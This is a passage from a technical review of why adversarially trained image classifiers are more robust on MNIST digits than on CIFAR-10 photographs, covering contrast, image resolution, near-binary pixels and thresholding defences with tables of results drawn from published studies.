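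The exponent B is universal, but the multiplier A = Cg depends on the network, so two networks with the same exponent can differ greatly in robustness. Suppose the relative loss of accuracy grows in proportion to ε in two networks, so that both have B = 1, but it reaches 100% at ε = 0.3 in the first and at ε = 0.03 in the second. Over the range from 0 to 0.3, the first has R = 0.5 and the second has R = 0.05. This difference is about the size of the gap that Kunhardt and colleagues measured.

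The two papers also used different budgets. On CIFAR-10, Cubuk and colleagues fitted the law up to ε = 1/255, or about 0.004, for a 32-layer ResNet with 92.6% clean accuracy. Kunhardt and colleagues' smallest non-zero budget was three times as large. At larger budgets, the law no longer holds and the error levels off.

So the findings do not conflict. An exponent near 1 reveals little about a dataset, because it requires only that some images lie close to a class boundary and that the network responds smoothly to small changes. A dataset can still affect the multiplier. It can change C, by leaving more or fewer images nearly tied between two classes. It can also change g, the rate at which a given pixel change moves the logits. Under an L∞ budget, g depends on how many pixel values the attacker can alter at once.

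## Contrast, image size and the size of the perturbation

How fast an attack moves the logits depends partly on how widely an image's pixel values spread and how many pixel values it has. A change of 0.03 per pixel is tiny compared with the step from black background to white ink, but it is nearly a third of the range in a foggy photograph whose values all lie within 0.1 of each other. Researchers usually fix ε in raw pixel units, so the same ε can be a weak attack on one dataset and a strong one on another.

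MNIST images have more contrast and fewer pixel values than photographs, and both differences increase the size of the perturbation needed to fool a model. Contrast probably accounts for a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, and image size for a factor of two at most, whereas the gaps measured in the previous section ranged from a factor of 5 to 18.

### How contrast rescales the budget

Take a linear classifier with score s = w·x + b, and multiply the contrast of every image by α around some grey level m. Each image x becomes

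x′ = m + α(x − m)

A classifier for the new images can undo the change first and then apply the old rule:

s′(x′) = w·(m + (x′ − m)/α) + b

It gives every image the same score as before, but its weights are now w/α. As noted earlier, the smallest L∞ change that reaches the boundary of a linear classifier is |s| / Σ|wᵢ|. For the new classifier this is

|s| / Σ|wᵢ/α| = α · |s| / Σ|wᵢ|

Scaling the contrast by α scales the distance to the boundary by the same factor, so a budget of ε on the new images has the effect of ε/α on the old ones. In the first section, a change of 0.057 was needed to alter the three-pixel classifier's decision. At half contrast, the classifier's weights double and a change of 0.029 is enough.

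This argument also holds for nonlinear classifiers. Any classifier f has a counterpart f′ that undoes the contrast change and then applies f, and A(f′, ε) = A(f, ε/α) under both the L∞ and the L2 norm. The rule therefore also applies to the limit for any classifier, provided that the rescaling loses no information and leaves room to perturb pixels within the range 0 to 1. Strong contrast breaks this condition by pushing pixels to 0 or 1, as discussed in the next section.

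The rule can also be stated in terms of gradients. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that a small L∞ attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, where the norm is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Halving the contrast doubles every gradient entry for the counterpart classifier, so the same attack raises its loss by about twice as much.

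### When a retrained network follows the rule

A deep network trained from scratch on the rescaled images follows the rule only if training finds the counterpart. With plain gradient descent and no normalisation, this requires making the first layer's initial weights 1/α times as large, its learning rate 1/α² times as large, and its weight decay α² times as large. At half contrast, that means doubling the initial weights, quadrupling the learning rate and dividing the weight decay by four. With the old settings, the first layer's weights start out too small and change too slowly, and the network may learn a different function.

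Two common practices make these adjustments unnecessary. One is to standardise the images before they enter the network, which cancels the contrast change completely. The attacker's budget ε must still refer to raw pixels, because contrast has no effect at all if ε applies to the standardised values. The other is to use batch normalisation after the first layer, which rescales that layer's outputs to a fixed mean and spread and so removes the factor α. Any given set of weights then produces the same loss at either contrast, and training follows the same path, apart from small effects at the image borders. ResNets use batch normalisation, so they should follow the rule closely, but a plain LeNet may not.

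### The contrast of MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table below compares the pixel values of the two training sets. Its last two rows use the average L∞ changes that DeepFool needed to fool the LeNets of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pixel value | 0.131 | 0.473 |
| Standard deviation | 0.308 | 0.252 |
| Average change needed | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| The same in standard deviations | 0.32 | 0.060 |

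The standard deviation of pixel values in MNIST is 1.2 times that in CIFAR-10. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues normalised their CIFAR-10 images with a standard deviation of about 0.2, which would make the ratio 1.5. Their value is close to the average standard deviation within a single photograph, which leaves out differences in brightness between photographs. Correcting for contrast reduces the gap between these LeNets from a factor of nearly seven to between four and five and a half.

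The standard deviation may understate how much contrast helps on digits. Most of an MNIST image is black, and a purely black and white image with 13% white pixels has a standard deviation of only √(0.13 × 0.87) ≈ 0.34, even though the step from background to ink is 1. If networks rely mainly on such edges, and the useful edges in photographs are much fainter, MNIST's advantage could be larger than 1.5. We can't determine this from pixel statistics, but we can at least test whether the rule holds by retraining networks at different contrasts.

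### Networks retrained at half and double contrast

Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, trained separate networks at half, normal and double contrast for each of several datasets. They attacked each network with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the basic iterative method (essentially PGD without the random start), at budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. For MNIST they used a small convolutional network based on one by Mądry and colleagues.

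Contrast hardly affected clean accuracy on MNIST, which was 97.97% at half contrast, 98.34% at normal contrast and 98.44% at double contrast. The networks differed much more under attack. At ε = 2/255, the half-contrast network was 7 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the others, and the normal-contrast network was 2 to 4 points less accurate than the double-contrast one. Under FGSM at ε = 16/255, the half-contrast network was 33 points behind.

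These differences are close to what the rule predicts. At 2/255, the half-contrast network should be as accurate as the normal network at 4/255, and the double-contrast network as accurate as the normal network at 1/255. If accuracy falls roughly linearly at such small budgets, the first gap should be twice the second, as it approximately was. The 33-point gap is also plausible. The straight lines drawn in the previous section through another MNIST network's FGSM accuracies drop about 24 points between 16/255 and 32/255, and a real accuracy curve is probably steeper than that in the middle.

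The rule works less well for doubled contrast at larger budgets, where accuracy fell faster than on the normal images. Pan and Zufelt suggest that too much contrast destroys features that the network needs. On MNIST, doubling the contrast also can't have the effect the formula assumes, because most pixels are already at or near 0 or 1.

Pan and Zufelt used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Halving the contrast changed its clean accuracy by only about a point, and robustness mostly increased with contrast. But at a perturbation size of 16/255, the double-contrast network did worse than the normal one in several cases. Clipping could be responsible here too. Doubling the contrast around the mean pushes every pixel value below about 0.24 or above about 0.74 out of range, which is probably around a third of them.

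The evidence for halving contrast is cleaner, and it is also relevant to the images discussed later, which average a digit with a photograph. But Pan and Zufelt did not compare MNIST and CIFAR-10 at matched contrast, so their results support the rule but do not show how much of the gap it explains.

### Enlarging digits by copying pixels

An L∞ attacker can change every pixel value at once, so one might expect larger images to be easier to attack. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, separated size from content by replacing each MNIST pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. The digits become 56 × 56 pixels with b = 2 and 112 × 112 with b = 4, but the information in each image stays the same.

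Ordinarily trained networks were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, even though Shafahi and colleagues changed only the fully connected layer to fit the new size. But they proved that enlarging the images does not worsen the limit on any classifier's robustness. Under the L2 norm, the same limit applies at a perturbation budget b times as large.

The proof uses two operations. U enlarges an image by copying each pixel into a block, and D shrinks an enlarged image by averaging each block. Shrinking an enlarged digit gives back the original, so D(U(x)) = x. The operations affect the L2 length of a change as follows:

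- U repeats each entry of a change δ exactly b² times. The sum of squares grows by b², so ‖U(δ)‖₂ = b‖δ‖₂.
- D replaces the b² entries of each block with their average. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so ‖D(Δ)‖₂ ≤ ‖Δ‖₂ / b for any change Δ to an enlarged image.

Now suppose f is a classifier for ordinary digits. Build a classifier for enlarged digits that shrinks its input first, g(X) = f(D(X)). If an attacker adds Δ to an enlarged digit, then

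g(U(x) + Δ) = f(x + D(Δ))

Changing the enlarged digit by a length of at most bε changes the input to f by a length of at most ε. So g at budget bε is at least as robust as f at budget ε.

In the other direction, start with any classifier g for enlarged digits and build f(x) = g(U(x)). A change δ of length at most ε to the small digit reaches g as a change of length at most bε. So f at budget ε is at least as robust as g at budget bε. Whatever accuracy is possible for one size is therefore possible for the other, and the two limits are equal:

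limit for enlarged digits at bε = limit for ordinary digits at ε

Under the L∞ norm, the factor b disappears. Copying a pixel doesn't alter the largest change, so ‖U(δ)‖∞ = ‖δ‖∞. Averaging can't increase it, so ‖D(Δ)‖∞ ≤ ‖Δ‖∞. The same two constructions show that the limit at any ε is the same for both sizes. An attacker on the enlarged digits can change four or sixteen times as many pixels, but gains no advantage against a classifier that averages each block.

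Adversarially trained networks behaved much as the theorem predicts. The L2 perturbation needed to fool them doubled from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56, and doubled again at 112 × 112. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks are close to the limit. The scaling is only weak evidence for that, because a training method that reached half the limit at every size would produce the same pattern.

The same paper contains a theorem that adversarial examples are inevitable in high-dimensional data if no class is too concentrated in any part of the space of possible images. The theorem does not apply to enlarged digits, which are very concentrated because all the pixels in a block have the same value. It is also of little use for L∞ attacks, since at ε = 8/255 its lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative in any dimension.

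### Why ordinary training does worse on enlarged images

A robust classifier for enlarged digits only has to average each block, but ordinary training doesn't find it, and a linear example shows why. Suppose a classifier gives one pixel a weight of 1, and enlarging the image copies that pixel into a 2 × 2 block. The classifier could give each copy a weight of 0.25, or it could use the weights 1, −0.5, 0.75 and −0.25, which also sum to 1. The four copies are always equal on unaltered images, so both sets of weights produce the same scores and losses.

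An attacker can change the copies by different amounts. The absolute weights sum to 1 in the first version and 2.5 in the second, so an L∞ attack of the same size moves the score 2.5 times as far in the second. Ordinary training uses only images in which the copies agree, so the loss on those images does not favor the even weights.

The uneven weights can come from random initialization. In a linear classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a multiple of the image, so the weights on all four copies receive the same update at every step and their initial differences persist. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. When the training images occupy only some directions in pixel space, the first-layer weights in the unused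 directions keep their initial values. Under some conditions on the network's width, a small change in those directions is then enough to change the network's answer. With 2 × 2 copying, three quarters of the directions are unused. Smaller initial weights or a strong enough weight penalty makes the network more robust.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, dispute that this is the main cause. They argue that the leftover weights would shrink to zero if training continued to convergence, so the effect Melamed and colleagues describe comes from stopping early. In their model, each cluster of images has a small random offset in the surplus directions. The network learns weights that use these offsets, and an attacker can exploit those weights. They prove for networks with one hidden layer that more surplus directions make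 attacks easier, and that the L∞ change needed tends to zero. Exact pixel copying creates no such offsets, so Melamed and colleagues' explanation fits the enlarged digits better. The offsets may be more relevant to real photographs.

Both explanations concern surplus directions, and both datasets have many. Melamed and colleagues find that 153 directions carry 95% of the variance in MNIST, and 216 do in CIFAR-10. The remaining directions, about 80% of the total in MNIST and 93% in CIFAR-10, carry only the other 5%. The L2 perturbation in their theorem depends on the square root of this share of directions, so it would differ by only about 7% between the datasets.

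### Growth with the square root of image size

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues worked out how quickly vulnerability grows with size. Consider a single unit connected to n pixels. Standard initialisation gives it weights of typical size 1/√n, so that its output stays on the same scale however many inputs it has. An L∞ attack adds up n contributions of about ε/√n each, and shifts the output by about

n · ε/√n = ε√n

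Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to n because they held the average weight fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √n rule holds at the start of training for a wide class of fully connected and convolutional networks, almost regardless of depth and layer width. The proof does not cover residual networks, and average pooling weakens the effect.

They then tested whether the rule still holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained one convolutional network per size. All the networks had the same number of weights, with filters spread out on the larger images to cover similar parts of the picture. Clean accuracy did not depend on size. After ordinary training, the sum of absolute gradient entries on test images still grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability to PGD increased with it.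 On the training images, however, the gradients eventually became independent of size. The networks had learned to be smooth around the training images, but this smoothness did not generalize to new ones.

Adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size, and a large enough training budget removed it. For a given clean accuracy, the networks were then about equally robust at every size, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 × 32. So the √n rule, which describes what ordinary training tends to produce, is compatible with the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, which describes what is possible.

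The rule doesn't fit every result. If the L∞ change needed to fool a network falls in proportion to 1/√n, the L2 length of that change stays constant. But for the ordinary networks of Shafahi and colleagues, the L2 change needed became smaller when the digits were enlarged.

### Real images at several resolutions

A sharper photograph contains new detail that copied pixels do not. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, therefore started from high-resolution images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used datasets of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), dishes of food (Food-30), and AI-generated pictures labelled by the program that made them (ResynthDB). For each dataset they trained 64 networks, covering four architectures, four kinds of training or defence, and the four resolutions.

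For each network, they searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled it on each image, and recorded the mean squared change per pixel that was enough to fool it on 90% of them. The table gives the square root of that figure, a typical change per pixel, for the most robust network at each resolution. The last column converts it into L2 length, which also depends on the number of pixels.

| Dataset | Typical change, 64 pixels a side | Typical change, 400 pixels a side | Reduction | Growth in L2 length |
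|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 3.9 times | 1.6 times |
| Food-30 | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.4 times | 2.6 times |
| ResynthDB | 0.0084 | 0.0018 | 4.8 times | 1.3 times |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report the reduction as about 6 to over 20 times because they use squared changes. From 64 to 400 pixels a side, the number of pixels grows 39-fold and its square root 6.25-fold. The typical change would fall by a factor of 6.25 if the √n rule held exactly, and would stay the same if size had no effect. Without squaring, the measured reductions lie between these two cases. Networks without any defence varied more, with the typical change on ResynthDB falling by about 3 times for one architecture and more than 11 times for another.

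Nearly all of the networks in the table were adversarially trained, so adversarial training did not remove the effect here, although it did for copied pixels. But the sharper images in this experiment had more detail as well as more pixels, and clean accuracy was typically higher on them. A network that relies on fine detail for accuracy may also be easier to attack through that detail. This would fit the large effect on ResynthDB, where the cues that identify a generator are probably faint.

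Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call the findings on enlarged digits inconclusive because the setting is so simple, and leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause the trend. The first half of the proof above narrows this down for L∞ attacks. A classifier can always shrink a high-resolution image by averaging pixels before classifying it, and averaging never increases the largest pixel change. The limit on robustness at high resolution must therefore be at least as high as the limit for the shrunken images. If networks are more vulnerable to L∞ attacks at high resolution, it must be because they fall short of that limit.

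Pan and Zufelt also resized their images. Networks trained on 14 × 14 digits were the most robust to nearly every attack, and those trained on 56 × 56 digits tended to be less robust. But on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs in 100 classes, the original 32 × 32 size was best. Shrinking the photographs probably removed too much of the detail needed to tell the classes apart.

Pan and Zufelt tried several learning rates and two optimisation methods on CIFAR-10, but no network they trained from scratch on 16 × 16 or 64 × 64 images exceeded 65% clean accuracy. They had to start from the weights of the 32 × 32 network instead, and suspect that the resulting networks fitted the resized images poorly. The cause was probably the training setup, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images without losing accuracy. Pan and Zufelt's CIFAR-10 runs can't separate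 the effect of image size from that of poor training.

Higher resolution doesn't always make models less robust. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared models that answer questions about images. With one family of image encoders, higher resolution made the models more robust to stronger attacks on most tasks. With another, the effect depended on the task.

### How much of the gap remains

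The √n rule predicts a factor of √(3072/784) ≈ 2 between CIFAR-10 and MNIST at their original sizes. Together with the contrast factor of 1.2 to 1.5, this could explain a difference of about 2.4 to 3 times in the L∞ change needed. That would reduce the gap from nearly sevenfold to between two- and threefold for the LeNets of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and from about fourteenfold to around fivefold for the pair of networks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Multiplying the two factors assumes that they act independently, which nobody has tested on these datasets.

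Image size can't explain any of the gap that Kunhardt and colleagues found, because their digits had the same size and number of colour channels as the photographs. If anything, copying the digits into three channels made MNIST more vulnerable, because it added surplus directions of the kind that make ordinary networks easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues likewise found CIFAR-10 far more vulnerable than 56 × 56 digits, which have almost the same number of dimensions.

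Image size also poorly explains the gap after adversarial training. Copying pixels does not change the L∞ limit, and adversarial training can remove most of the harm it does. The contrast factor applies to adversarially trained networks and to the limit itself, but a factor of 1.5 is small compared with the nearly tenfold difference in perturbation budget between the two networks of Mądry and colleagues.

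## Nearly black-and-white pixels

Contrast measures how widely pixel values spread, but not whether they leave a gap in the middle. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, and a network can use the gap between the two to cancel an attack. This makes L∞ attacks much less effective and probably explains much of the digit networks' advantage after adversarial training. It explains less of their advantage after ordinary training, because networks trained that way mostly don't use the gap. The gap also doesn't protect against L2 attacks.

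### How a threshold undoes an attack

An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.3 can raise a black pixel (0) to no more than 0.3 and lower a white pixel (1) to no less than 0.7. If the classifier first sets every value below 0.5 to 0 and every other value to 1, the rest of the network receives the original pixel values.

A grey pixel of 0.4 is not safe, because the attacker can raise it to 0.7, and the threshold then outputs 1 instead of 0. Here the threshold makes the attack worse by turning a change of 0.3 into a change of 1.

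A pixel of value x is safe if |x − 0.5| > ε. If every pixel in a dataset is exactly 0 or 1, all of them are safe at any budget below 0.5. Write T for the threshold and f for any classifier. Then, on that dataset,

A(f∘T, ε) = A(f, 0) for every ε < 0.5

The robust accuracy of the combined classifier equals the clean accuracy of f. The highest accuracy any classifier can reach on a purely black-and-white dataset is therefore the same at ε = 0.49 as with no attack, whether the images show digits or objects.

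MNIST images are nearly black and white. According to *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), about 82% of their pixels are near 0 and 8% are near 1. The rest are mostly grey pixels at the edges of strokes. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) found that an attacker could push 47 of the 784 pixels in the median MNIST image across the threshold.

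### Thresholds in front of ordinary networks

Chen and colleagues put a rounding step in front of networks trained on unaltered images. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would disable a gradient-based attack, so they used a smooth approximation of rounding when computing the gradient. Rounding to two levels raised their MNIST network's robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 from 0% to 75.4% and lowered its clean accuracy only from 99.2% to 98.8%. Retraining on rounded images raised robust accuracy further, to 80.9%.

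These figures are probably too high. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* combined many attacks and kept the most successful one for each image, which left a similar network with 64% accuracy. The median change needed to fool that network was 0.34, the same as for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) also reports that an ordinary network with binarised inputs is about as robust as the adversarially trained one.

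So a single rounding step can provide much of the L∞ robustness that adversarial training achieves on MNIST. But near-binary pixels alone do not make a network robust. The networks without rounding were trained on the same digits and still failed completely at ε = 0.3.

For small budgets, Chen and colleagues could prove that their defence works. If k pixels of an image can cross the threshold, the attacker can produce at most 2ᵏ rounded images. When the network classifies all of them correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed. This check certified 96.4% of the test images at ε = 0.1, but only 25% at 0.2 and 4.3% at 0.3. At 0.3, nearly all of the uncertified images had too many combinations to check, so the low figure doesn't mean that the defence fails there.

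Rounding works much less well on photographs. The table shows how Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, retrained on rounded images, perform under attack at only 2/255. The last column gives an estimate of how many pixel values lie within 2/255 of a rounding boundary, assuming values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Levels per colour value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Values that can cross a boundary |
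|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 46.4% | 2% |
| 8 | 92.3% | 28.1% | 11% |
| 16 | 94.2% | 13.8% | 24% |
| 32 | 94.8% | 6.1% | 49% |
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.0% | 4.2% | – |

Using few levels removes shades the network needs to recognise objects, but using many puts the boundaries so close together that a small change often crosses one. Digит images avoid this trade-off because two levels preserve almost everything that matters. Chen and colleagues also tried fitting the levels to the most common colours in the photographs, but this did not solve the problem.

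Networks can learn thresholds through adversarial training, without built-in rounding. Schmidt and colleagues note that robust MNIST networks learn thresholding filters. In the network of Mądry and colleagues, only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer were active after adversarial training. Each had a single non-zero weight, so it computed ReLU(αx − β), where x is a pixel's value and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The filter's output therefore stays at zero when a change to a black pixel leaves αx below β.

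### Two models of the data

Schmidt and colleagues used two simplified data models to work out how pixel values affect the number of examples needed for robustness. Both models have two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and images of d pixels.

In the **Gaussian model**, an image is a class pattern plus bell-shaped noise:

x = yθ* + noise, with standard deviation σ in each pixel

The pattern θ* has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The noise can be as large as σ = c·d^(1/4) for a small constant c. In a large image, the noise in any single pixel therefore hides the pattern, and a classifier has to combine many pixels. Schmidt and colleagues proved three results, each with its own constant:

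- **Clean accuracy needs one example.** A linear classifier with weights w = yx, taken from a single example, has an error of at most 1% with high probability.
- **Robustness is possible with more examples.** Averaging yx over n examples gives a robust error of at most 1% with high probability if n ≥ c₁ε²√d. This holds for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. Below that range, one example is enough.
- **No algorithm needs many fewer.** When the noise is at its largest and n ≤ c₂ε²√d / log d, the expected robust error of any learned classifier is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is close to guessing.

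A rough calculation shows where ε²√d comes from. The class pattern contributes about d to the score w·x. With one example, the noise contributes about σ²√d = c²d. If c is small, this is smaller than d, so clean accuracy is high.

An L∞ attacker can shift the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|. With one training example, each weight is mostly noise of size σ, so the shift is about εσd, and the attack succeeds once ε exceeds about 1/σ. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n, so the shift falls to about εσd/√n, which is smaller than d when n > ε²σ². Since σ² is proportional to √d, the number of examples needed is proportional to ε²√d.

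The lower bound applies to every algorithm because it depends only on what can be learned from n examples. The best estimate of each entry of θ* is typically about √n/σ in size. If all d estimates are smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimated pattern from images of class +1 and add it to images of class −1. After that, nothing the learner could have learned from the examples separates the classes. The logarithm appears because the attacker has to cancel the largest of the d estimates as well as the typical ones.

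In the **Bernoulli model**, every pixel is either −1 or +1. It matches the class pattern with probability ½ + τ and has the opposite value otherwise. One example is again enough for 1% clean error if τ is at least about d^(−1/4). For an image of d = 10,000 pixels, τ = 0.123 is enough, so each pixel matches the class pattern only 62% of the time.

Linear classifiers still need many examples to become robust in this model. Above ε = 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however many examples it learns from. But if the pixels are thresholded at zero, the classifier learned from one example has a robust error of at most 1% for every ε < 1. The pixels here span a range of 2, so ε = 1 corresponds to 0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. In the 10,000-pixel example, the limit of 3τ for linear classifiers corresponds to about 0.18.

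The two models are equally easy to learn in the ordinary sense, but one needs about √d times as many examples for robustness at a fixed ε. The √d factor is not a quantitative prediction for MNIST and CIFAR-10, because real digits and objects don't consist of one pattern per class plus independent noise.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on real images by replacing the first convolutional layer with a fixed one that has two outputs per pixel:

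ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε))

Later layers can subtract the second output from the first. The result is 0 for every pixel value up to ε and 1 − 2ε for every value from 1 − ε upwards. At ε = 0.3, a black pixel gives 0 and a white pixel gives 0.4, even after an attacker changes them by up to 0.3.

On MNIST, networks with this layer needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. At ε = 0.1, the layer brought robustness close to the best published results without any other change to the network or its training. On CIFAR-10, it made no significant difference. This is unsurprising if the layer was set to a typical CIFAR-10 budget, such as ε = 8/255. At that setting, the first output is x − 0.03 for all but the darkest pixels and the second is zero for all but the brightest, so the layer hardly changes a photograph.

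### The same labels with different pixel values

The Gaussian and Bernoulli models differ in more than their pixel values. Ding and colleagues looked for a cleaner comparison and began with two artificial datasets that a perfect classifier can label without error. Images in both datasets are spread uniformly over all combinations of pixel values between 0 and 1.

In one dataset, the label depends only on whether the first pixel is above ½. An attack succeeds when that pixel is within ε of ½, so the perfect classifier's robust error is 2ε. In the other, the label depends on whether the sum of all the pixels is above d/2. The robust error is then at least

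1 − 1/(4dε²)

For d = 784 and ε = 0.1, the perfectly accurate classifier has a robust error of 20% on the first dataset and at least 97% on the second. The second figure is so high because the sum of 784 random pixels usually lies within about 16 of its average, and the attacker can shift it by 78. A classifier that always gives the same answer would have a lower robust error on the second dataset, 50%.

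For real images, Ding and colleagues altered the pixel values, kept the labels, and trained new networks on each version. They used ordinary training to measure clean accuracy and PGD-based adversarial training to measure robust accuracy. The robust accuracies below therefore show how much robustness was achievable, not how vulnerable ordinary networks are.

They made digits less binary by **smoothing** them:

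x̃ = max(x, meanₛ(x))

Here meanₛ(x) replaces each pixel with the average of an s × s block, and the maximum keeps white ink white. This adds a grey halo around each stroke. With s = 3, a black pixel beside a straight white edge has three white pixels in its block and becomes 3/9 ≈ 0.33. An attacker with ε = 0.3 can then raise it above a threshold of 0.5. All the networks in the table below were LeNets.

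| MNIST version | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarised | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| Smoothed, s = 2 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| Smoothed, s = 3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 91.3% |
| Smoothed, s = 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| Smoothed, s = 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |

Smoothing the digits barely affected ordinary training, but robust accuracy fell by 15 percentage points from the most binary version to the smoothest. Even the smoothest digits were far more robust than photographs. Smoothing leaves the centres of strokes white and the distant background black, so it removes only part of the advantage that thresholds provide.

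Ding and colleagues made photographs more binary by **saturating** them:

x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image stays the same. Larger values of p push pixels towards 0 and 1, and smaller ones pull them towards mid-grey. A pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.91 at p = 16. As p goes to infinity, every pixel value becomes 0 or 1. The networks were wide ResNets.

| CIFAR-10 version | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
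|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| Original (p = 2) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| p = 3 | 94.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% |
| p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| p = 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| p = 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| p = ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Robust accuracy rose by 36 percentage points from the original images to p = 16, while the clean accuracy of ordinary networks fell by only two. At p = 16, the adversarially trained network's prediction was the same before and after the attack on 98.4% of images, so nearly all its errors under attack were on images it had already misclassified.

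Thresholding would explain why robust accuracy levels off near 80%. The stored pixel values closest to mid-grey are 127 and 128 out of 255. Saturation moves them 0.125 away from 0.5 at p = 8 and 0.25 away at p = 16, both well beyond the attack's budget of 0.031. The attack therefore cannot change the output of a network that uses only whether each value is light or dark. Ordinary networks trained on the purely binary photographs reached 80.3%, close to where robust accuracy levels off. The adversarially trained networks probably learned to ignore the shades, which would also explain why their clean accuracy at p = 16 was 13 points below that of ordinary networks.

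The equation for binary images extends this to much larger budgets. With a threshold in front of it, the ordinary network trained on binary photographs keeps its 80.3% accuracy at ε = 0.3, the budget used for MNIST. Binary pixels are therefore enough to make object images robust to very large L∞ changes. Saturation also increases contrast, but higher contrast alone only rescales the budget and can't make the attack fail completely.

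The differences between versions persisted in larger networks. With an eighth of the standard number of channels, the LeNet had 94.5% robust accuracy on binarised digits, 87.1% on the originals and 66.2% on those smoothed with s = 5. With four times the standard number, robust accuracy was 98.0%, 94.9% and 88.4%, no better than at the standard size.

Ding and colleagues also brightened and darkened the photographs by gamma correction, x̃ = x^γ, with γ from 0.6 to 1.4. This barely changed the clean accuracy of ordinary networks, but both the clean and robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied considerably. An incidental property such as exposure can therefore affect measured robustness.

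### Clothes and their outlines

Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothes, with the same image size, number of classes and number of examples as MNIST. Ding and colleagues compared the original pictures with binary outlines produced by an edge detector, using the same settings as for MNIST.

| | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy |
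|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Edges only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The outlines contain less information and are harder to classify, but they gave much higher robust accuracy.

Results on the original Fashion-MNIST images also show that thresholding does not help all simple greyscale images equally. When Chen and colleagues rounded the pixels to two levels and retrained an ordinary network, its accuracy under attack was only 41.4% at ε = 0.1, a third of the perturbation limit they used for digits. Clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 86.4%.

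### Room for perturbation and distance between classes

Ding and colleagues tested two other explanations for their results. One is that binary images leave the attacker less room. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the attacker can make a black pixel brighter but not darker. The range available to each pixel is

min(x + ε, 1) − max(x − ε, 0)

The range of allowed values is 2ε wide for a mid-grey pixel and ε wide for a black or white one. These differences multiply across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so the space of allowed changes is on average about 2²⁹⁸⁸ times as large for the original photographs as for the binary ones.

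To test whether this matters, they let PGD move pixels outside the range from 0 to 1. Accuracy under attack fell from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original CIFAR-10 images, stayed at 79.4% at p = 16, and fell from 79.7% to 79.4% on binary photographs. The largest drop was on binarised MNIST, from 98.1% to 96.1%. The extra range barely helped the attacker, as one would expect if the networks rely on thresholds, since making a black pixel darker does not bring it closer to white.

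The other explanation is that pushing pixels towards 0 and 1 moves the classes further apart. For each image, Ding and colleagues measured the average L2 distance to the nearest tenth of the images in other classes. They then averaged the smallest tenth of these distances within each class. Across the altered datasets, larger distances generally went with higher robust accuracy.

But robust accuracy still differs when the distances between classes are equal. The contrast of original and binarised digits was reduced until the distance between classes matched that of smoothed digits. At a distance of 7.12, robust accuracy was 91.3% for smoothed digits, 94.6% for original digits and 98.6% for binarised digits. The ranking was the same at distances of 7.01 and 6.85.

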